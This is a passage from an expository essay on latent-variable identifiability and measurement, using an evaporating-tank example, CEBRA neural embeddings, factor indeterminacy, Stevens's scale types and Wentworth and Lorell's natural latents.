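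No general result covers latents that are only approximately independent. In the evaporating tank, where the encoder returns e instead of salinity, a small violation has little effect. If salinity is 0.1 times temperature plus e, and temperature and e have unit variance, then e has a correlation of 0.995 with salinity. With a coefficient of 0.5, the correlation is 0.89. The form of dependence is known in this example, and the effect may differ for other forms.

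### Consistency in neural recordings

Researchers who work with real recordings have to look for indirect signs of recovery. The most prominent attempt in neuroscience is CEBRA, which Schneider, Lee and Mathis (2023) introduced in *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioural and neural analysis*. Its encoder is a convolutional network that turns a short window of neural activity into a few features, called an embedding. Training uses a form of InfoNCE in which positive pairs are moments with similar behaviour (CEBRA-Behaviour) or moments close together in time (CEBRA-Time). Behaviour or time serves as the auxiliary variable, but the encoder takes only neural activity as input.

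Schneider and colleagues first simulated 100 neurons driven by two latents. Over 100 runs, CEBRA-Behaviour had a higher linear R² with the true latents than a VAE guided by labels and two common visualisation methods. They then used recordings from rats running in both directions along a 1.6-metre track. The recordings came from the hippocampus, a brain region known to represent location.

The CEBRA paper measured how consistent embeddings were across rats by fitting a linear map from one rat's embedding to another's and computing R². The rats' recordings had no time points in common, so it matched the embeddings by behaviour. CEBRA-Behaviour was more consistent than the other methods, both across rats and across repeated runs on the same data. Training a single model on several animals raised consistency across animals further without making position harder to decode.

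Each rat contributed different neurons, so these scores are evidence that the embeddings capture something real that the rats share. The decoding results also support this. The median error in decoding a rat's position was 5.8 centimetres with position and direction as labels, compared with 44.7 centimetres with shuffled labels. The embedding from shuffled labels also had no clear structure, so the architecture alone does not produce the result.

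The scores are weaker evidence that the features are the true latents. A linear R² can't show that any single feature corresponds to a single latent. Matched moments from two rats share only the behaviour, so the score can't show whether the embeddings agree about anything else, such as how alert the rats were. Schneider and colleagues also chose their settings to maximise average consistency between runs, so a new study with the same settings might score lower.

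CEBRA-Time used no behavioural labels, yet it produced an embedding much like the one based on position. This agreement is better evidence than a second run with the same labels would be. However, the two versions are not independent checks, because a rat stays close to the same place on the track from one moment to the next, so pairs chosen by time also have similar positions.

Later comparisons have used CEBRA as a baseline for prediction. *BRAID* (2025), which models neural activity and behaviour together with external inputs, gave CEBRA both the sensory inputs and the neural activity. Because CEBRA does not learn a decoder, the comparison used nearest-neighbour regression to predict behaviour and neural activity from CEBRA's embeddings. Like the decoding tests on MEG data, this comparison does not show whether an embedding has recovered the latents.

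### Agreement without recovery

Training runs that share a bias can produce the same wrong answer. Suppose the true mixing function in Buchholz and Schölkopf's VAE experiment is close to the earlier rotation by an angle of r². If every run learns an ordinary rotation of the observations, R² is 1 between any two runs but only about 0.04 between each run and the true latents.

A shared auxiliary variable can cause the same problem. Suppose two laboratories each have a tank in which warm water evaporates, and both use the hour as u. Their instruments differ, as the rats' neurons do, but both encoders return temperature and e. The laboratories' results would agree almost perfectly, although neither laboratory would have measured salinity.

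To expose this mistake, the analyst has to change something that might be responsible for the agreement, because more runs or more tanks of the same kind would not reveal it. She could put a lid on her tank to stop the evaporation and train a second encoder on readings from the same instruments. With the lid on, temperature and salinity are independent at each hour, so the second encoder would return those two. The two encoders would then differ in one output when applied to the original readings, even though each had matched every earlier run under its own conditions.

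## What an identified variable can be said to measure

Suppose the analyst wants to report that output 1 of her encoder measures the tank's temperature. In *Validity and Truth*, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh (2017) call a test valid for an attribute if and only if its scores measure that attribute. They argue that what it takes for scores to measure an attribute depends on one's theory of measurement. Identifiability theorems suggest one answer, but it rests on several premises.

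### From a theorem to a measurement

The full argument is:

1. The readings come from some model in a class M, such as the models in which f is smooth and invertible and the latents are independent at each hour.
2. The fitted model also belongs to M and gives exactly the same distribution of readings.
3. The other conditions of an identifiability theorem hold, such as the variability assumption.
4. Therefore, each output equals one of the true latents, up to the ambiguity that the theorem allows.

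This gives the analyst a latent variable, s₁. To interpret it as temperature, she still needs other information, such as a few readings taken at known temperatures.

Premise 3 is the easiest to check, because she can examine the fitted model. Premise 2 never holds exactly with finite data, and Nielsen and colleagues showed that models with nearly the same distribution can have very different features. Premise 1 is the most serious problem, because the theorem compares the members of M only with one another. A model outside M may fit equally well and have different latents. In the evaporating tank, the model with temperature and e belongs to M and the model with temperature and salinity does not, yet both fit the readings perfectly at every hour.

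Psychologists face the same problem when they infer traits from test answers. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, point out that a model with five continuous factors implies the same means, variances and covariances as a model with six types of person. The five well-known personality factors might therefore be six personality types. In a smaller case, where each reading is λⱼz plus independent noise, the covariance between readings j and k is λⱼλₖ whether z is a standard Gaussian or equals 1 or −1 with equal probability, so covariances can't show whether the tank warms gradually or switches between two states.

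In this case, the analyst can do better by using the whole distribution, because the joint fourth moments of the readings differ. Most theorems on nonlinear mixing use the whole distribution, so they are less exposed to this kind of rival, though still exposed to rivals like the one in the evaporating tank.

A model can fit well even when its latent variable does not vary between people. In an example by Wood that Borsboom and colleagues cite, people toss coins and the analyst treats each result as an answer to a test question. The data fit the Rasch model perfectly, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on a person's ability and the question's difficulty. If each person tosses ten fair coins, the number of heads has a standard deviation of 1.6, so some people appear more able than others. A second round of tosses would show that these differences are due to chance, because the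 two sets of scores would be uncorrelated.

Suppes and Zanotti proved more generally that for any three two-valued variables with a joint distribution, some latent variable makes them conditionally independent. One such latent variable is their joint pattern, which has eight possible values. Fixing the pattern fixes all three variables, so they are independent given it. A hidden-class model is therefore a substantial claim only if it limits the number of classes.

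### The choice of pairs or auxiliary variable

The analyst's choice of data also determines which variables she can find. By the theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues, an encoder trained on pairs of readings taken before and after a brief burst of heating recovers salinity, because salinity stays the same within each pair. If she also adds just enough salt during each burst to keep the water's density constant, the same method recovers density instead. Both are real properties of the water, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

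The identified variable's dependence on the choice of pairs need not be a defect. A thermometer responds to temperature rather than salinity because someone designed it to, and choosing pairs is also a way of designing an instrument. The dependence is a problem when the analyst doesn't know what the pairs hold fixed, as with many image augmentations.

A researcher can compare choices that should lead to the same latents. Borsboom and colleagues discuss a test with three questions, a, b and c. If a latent were only the procedure used to measure it, questions a and b would by definition measure one latent, and b and c another. Someone who thinks all three questions measure one trait expects the results from the two pairs to agree.

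With three probes in the tank, the analyst can train two encoders for probe 2, one using probe 1 as the second view and the other using probe 3. If the assumptions hold for both pairs, each output of one encoder is an invertible function of one output of the other, so their rank correlation is 1 or −1. If a current that is both warm and salty flows past probe 1, the errors between probes 1 and 2 no longer act on each latent separately, and the encoders will probably disagree. Disagreement with ample data shows that an assumption or the training has failed, but agreement is weaker evidence that both are sound, because the encoders could share a bias, as repeated training runs could.

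### Scale types

Even if every premise holds, the ambiguity limits what the analyst can say about temperature. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by the transformations that leave their form unchanged. An ordinal scale allows any increasing function, an interval scale allows x′ = ax + b, as in converting Centigrade to Fahrenheit, and a ratio scale allows only x′ = ax, where a is positive in both formulas. As *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains, Stevens held that one should use only statistics that do not depend on which legitimate version of the scale one has.

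The ambiguities in identifiability theorems are also sets of transformations, so we can match them to these scales. The table uses three days when the tank is at 10, 20 and 40 °C.

| What remains unknown | Possible outputs | Scale type | What the analyst can say |
|---|---|---|---|
| A smooth invertible function | 1, 8, 64 | Ordinal, up to reversal | The second day lies between the other two |
| A shift and a scale | 50, 68, 104 | Interval, up to reversal | The second change is twice the first |
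| A positive scale only | 510, 528, 564 | Ratio | The third day's absolute temperature is 7 per cent above the second's |
| A rotation with salinity | Depends on the salinity | None | Nothing about temperature alone |

In the first row the outputs are the cubes of the temperatures, divided by 1,000, so the second change is eight times the first instead of twice. If she knows that one reading came from warmer water than another, such as one taken by day and one on a colder night, she can tell whether larger outputs mean warmer water. Over a narrow range, the outputs also nearly preserve the ratio of two changes, because a smooth function with nonzero slope is nearly straight there. For temperatures of 20, 20.1 and 20.3 degrees, the second change is twice the first, and in the cubes it is 2.03 times the first. But the unknown function might bend much more sharply than a cube, so she doesn't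 know how narrow the range has to be.

The second row uses the Fahrenheit scale, where the ratio of differences, (104 − 68)/(68 − 50), is 2, as it is in Celsius. The ratio of the last two temperatures is 2 in Celsius but 1.53 in Fahrenheit, so this ratio is not meaningful on either scale. The third row uses degrees Rankine, which start at absolute zero. Linear mixing would give a scale of this type, except that the sign would be undetermined, if the instruments had no unknown offset.

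If a rotation mixes the variables, an output does not measure any one of them even on a nominal scale, the weakest of Stevens's types. A nominal scale requires only that equal things get equal labels. Suppose two states have the same standardised temperature, s₁ = 1, but salinities s₂ of 0 and 2. After a 45-degree rotation, the output (s₁ + s₂)/√2 is 0.71 for the first state and 2.12 for the second, so equal temperatures get different labels.

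For Stevens, a scale's type comes from empirical operations, such as marking off equal degrees by equal expansions of a liquid, but in identifiability theory it comes from the assumed model. The video model of Klindt and colleagues, for example, fixes each latent's units by assuming a particular distribution of changes between frames. If temperature changes in the tank followed that distribution only on a logarithmic scale, the encoder would return the logarithm of temperature, and the analyst would wrongly treat ratios of differences in the encoder's output as ratios of temperature differences.

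### Using an output in place of the latent

*The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* treats a learned output as a proxy measurement of a latent variable. It calls the measurement causally valid for a particular quantity if calculating that quantity with the proxy gives the same result as with the true variable.

An unknown invertible function can make the estimate of an average effect wrong, even in its sign. Suppose the tank's temperature is 10 degrees half the time and 30 the other half, and a new thermostat holds it at 21, which raises the average by one degree. If the encoder returns the square of the temperature, the average output falls from 500 to 441, and the thermostat seems to cool the water. The same problem arises if the latent is the treatment rather than the outcome. Both cases require a direct measurement of the latent, or a measure of association that no invertible function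 can change, such as mutual information.

The ambiguity does no harm if temperature is only something to adjust for. For example, an analyst may want to estimate the effect of light on algae when bright days are also warm. She can adjust for temperature by comparing days with equal outputs, because those days also have equal temperatures. If she has to adjust for both temperature and salinity, the outputs can mix the two, provided that the mixture is invertible and her method of adjustment is flexible enough.

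The paper also proposes T-MEX, a test of whether each output depends on the right latents. It checks whether each output is independent of each latent, given all the other latents. The score is the number of results that differ from the theory's prediction. In a simulation, one output was supposed to depend on latent 1 but not on two other latents causally related to latent 1.

| Encoder | R² with latent 1 | R² with latent 2 | R² with latent 3 | Average T-MEX score |
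|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Insufficiently trained | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 1.18 |
| Deliberately mixed with latents 2 and 3 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 2.00 |

The first encoder's score is close to 0.1, the value expected from false alarms when two independence tests are run at the 5 per cent level. Its R² with latents 2 and 3 is high because the latents are linked, not because the encoder is faulty. The error in an estimated causal effect tracked the T-MEX score, whereas R² predicted it poorly.

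The paper then applied the test to 2,400 models that detect grooming in videos of ants, some of which the experimenters had exposed to a pathogen. Among models with over 80 per cent accuracy, those with a score of 0 had smaller errors in the estimated effect of exposure than those with a score of 1 (p = 0.0047). Like MCC and R², T-MEX requires samples with known values of the true variables, so the analyst could not compute it from the tank's readings alone.

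### Causes or summaries

An encoder's output is a function of the readings, so one might say that it only summarises them. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes the statistician Brian Everitt's version of this view. Everitt held that latent variables are never more than what the observed variables contain and the model specifies, so "verbal ability" is shorthand for the correlation between certain test scores. He still thought latent variables could be extremely helpful to a scientist willing to let them stand for theoretical concepts.

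The evaporating tank example supports this view. If both descriptions fit every reading, the readings do not determine which is true. An analyst who only wants to predict future readings under the same conditions can use either.

Borsboom and colleagues reply that people who use latent variable models already treat latents as real. They distinguish reflective models, in which the observations depend on the latent, from formative models, in which the latent summarises the observations. In a reflective model, for example, people's dominance affects whether they agree that they would make good military leaders. Socioeconomic status is formative because it combines income, education and neighbourhood, and a pay rise changes someone's status rather than the other way round. The equation x = f(s) is reflective, so it makes sense only if the latent, such as the water's temperature, exists before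 anyone measures it.

They also argue that an estimate can be wrong only if there is a true value to compare it with. An analyst who worries that her estimate is two degrees too high assumes that the water has a temperature. Someone who replaces truth with good fit has trouble saying what she is estimating. Suppose temperature and e have unit variance at some hour, and salinity is half the temperature plus e. The second latent's correlation with temperature is then 0 if the description uses e and 0.45 if it uses salinity. If "true" meant only "fits the data", both numbers would be correct.

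This is a good argument about what the model means, but it does not show that any particular latent exists. Borsboom and colleagues make this point themselves with the coin-toss example. Experiments provide better evidence than fit does. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* counts a model of latent causes as true if it agrees with the results of randomised studies. In the evaporating tank, heating the water changes the salinity but not e, so an experiment with a salinity meter would show whether the second output follows salinity or e.

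Psychologists also disagree about what kind of cause a latent variable is. Suppose 1,000 people each take an intelligence test once, and a single factor explains the correlations between their answers. Borsboom and colleagues accept that differences in this factor may cause people's scores to differ, but they deny that the model shows intelligence acting as a cause within any one person, because the data don't show how any person varies. A model can fit a population without fitting the individuals in it. Height, by contrast, does act as a cause within a person, since putting on thick-soled shoes has the same effect on someone's reach as being taller.

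In *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom (2017) discusses Weinberger's objection that a latent variable can be a cause only if it acts within individuals. The distinction between variation within individuals and differences between them also matters for the choice of data. A long record from one tank is evidence about what happens when that tank warms up, but single readings from 1,000 tanks are evidence about this only if all the tanks work the same way.

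The wider dispute continues. Replication Index's *Attack on the Pseudometricians* (2024) criticizes a prominent personality psychologist for comparing latent variables to the Easter bunny a year earlier.

### Known parameters, unknown scores

An older controversy concerns latent variables in models whose parameters are fully known. *Indeterminacy problems and the interpretation of factor analysis results* (1978) separates two problems. First, the data may not determine the parameters, though a strong theory of the subject can partly overcome this. Second, even known parameters may not determine the factors, which the paper calls a major stumbling block for interpretation.

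To see how this happens, take a Gaussian latent s with unit variance. Let ŝ be the best prediction of s from the noisy readings and d the remaining error, so that s = ŝ + d. Now define

s* = ŝ − d

The error d is independent of the readings and has a symmetric distribution. The joint distribution of s* and the readings is therefore the same as that of s and the readings, and s* satisfies the model equally well. The correlation between the two is

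var(ŝ) − var(d) = 1 − 2 var(d)

In the linear model of Richard and colleagues, with a noise variance of 0.5 in each view, the correlation between s and s* is 0.33 for one view, 0.71 for three and 0.90 for ten. If the noise variance were 2, the correlation for one view would be −0.33, so days that were warm according to s would tend to be cold according to s*.

A realist can answer that the tank had only one temperature at noon and that s* is an artificial variable that no accurate thermometer would track. The critic can accept this and point out that we need the thermometer to tell which variable is the temperature, because s and s* fit the model and the readings equally well.

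Hyvärinen and colleagues suggest that, with noise, identifiability could mean recovering the distribution of the latents given the readings. That distribution is the same for s and s*, so it gives no reason to prefer either. In practice people use predicted scores such as ŝ, which *Perfect inter-correlations of factor score predictors* (2015) describes as useful for justifying decisions about individuals. The problem does not arise in theorems for noiseless readings, because d is zero.

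Steiger reports in *Factor Analysis in the 1980's and the 1990's* that factor analysis became more firmly established than ever in the years after he took part in the controversy.

### Latents defined by what observations share

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) studies when one agent can translate its concepts into another's, for example between people and AI systems or between an old scientific theory and a new one. It does not rely on a true generating variable. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observables, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latents. Each agent's latent must make X₁ and X₂ conditionally independent, a condition called mediation. A natural latent must also satisfy redundancy, which means that X₁ and X₂ each determine it on their own.

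Temperature is their standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, the state of any sizeable region determines the temperature very precisely. Once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one region gives almost no further information about the state of another far away.

If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses. Alice's latent equals both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Once Bob's latent is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But they are the same quantity, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant, so Alice's latent cannot vary once Bob's is fixed.

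The converse also holds. Bob can use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, because conditioning on either one makes the two observables independent. For Alice's latent to be a function of Bob's whichever he chooses, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

Real cases satisfy these conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell prove a version of their theorem that allows for errors. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The two batches nearly always have the same majority, and knowing one batch leaves on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's majority. By the theorem, any latent that makes the batches independent, such as the coin's bias, leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

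The class of rival models is much wider here than in the theorems on nonlinear mixing. Bob's latents need not be continuous or independent of one another, and mixing functions need not be invertible. But a natural latent does not always exist. If X₁ and X₂ are single Gaussian readings with a correlation of 0.8, only a constant can be computed exactly from either one, and conditioning on a constant does not make them independent. The theorem for two noisy views has almost the opposite requirement, since it fails if the views agree perfectly.

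The theory guarantees only that two natural latents for the same observables are invertible functions of each other. If X₁ and X₂ are a litre of water from each end of a well-mixed tank, the natural latent is temperature and salinity together. Temperature and e would work equally well, because each pair determines the other. Treating the pair as one latent removes the disagreement about the evaporating tank, but it no longer separates temperature from salinity. The analyst could isolate temperature by comparing the water with the tank's glass wall, which shares the water's temperature but not its salt.

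Alice and Bob must therefore agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, much as the analyst had to choose her pairs. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents, and over which parts of the world.
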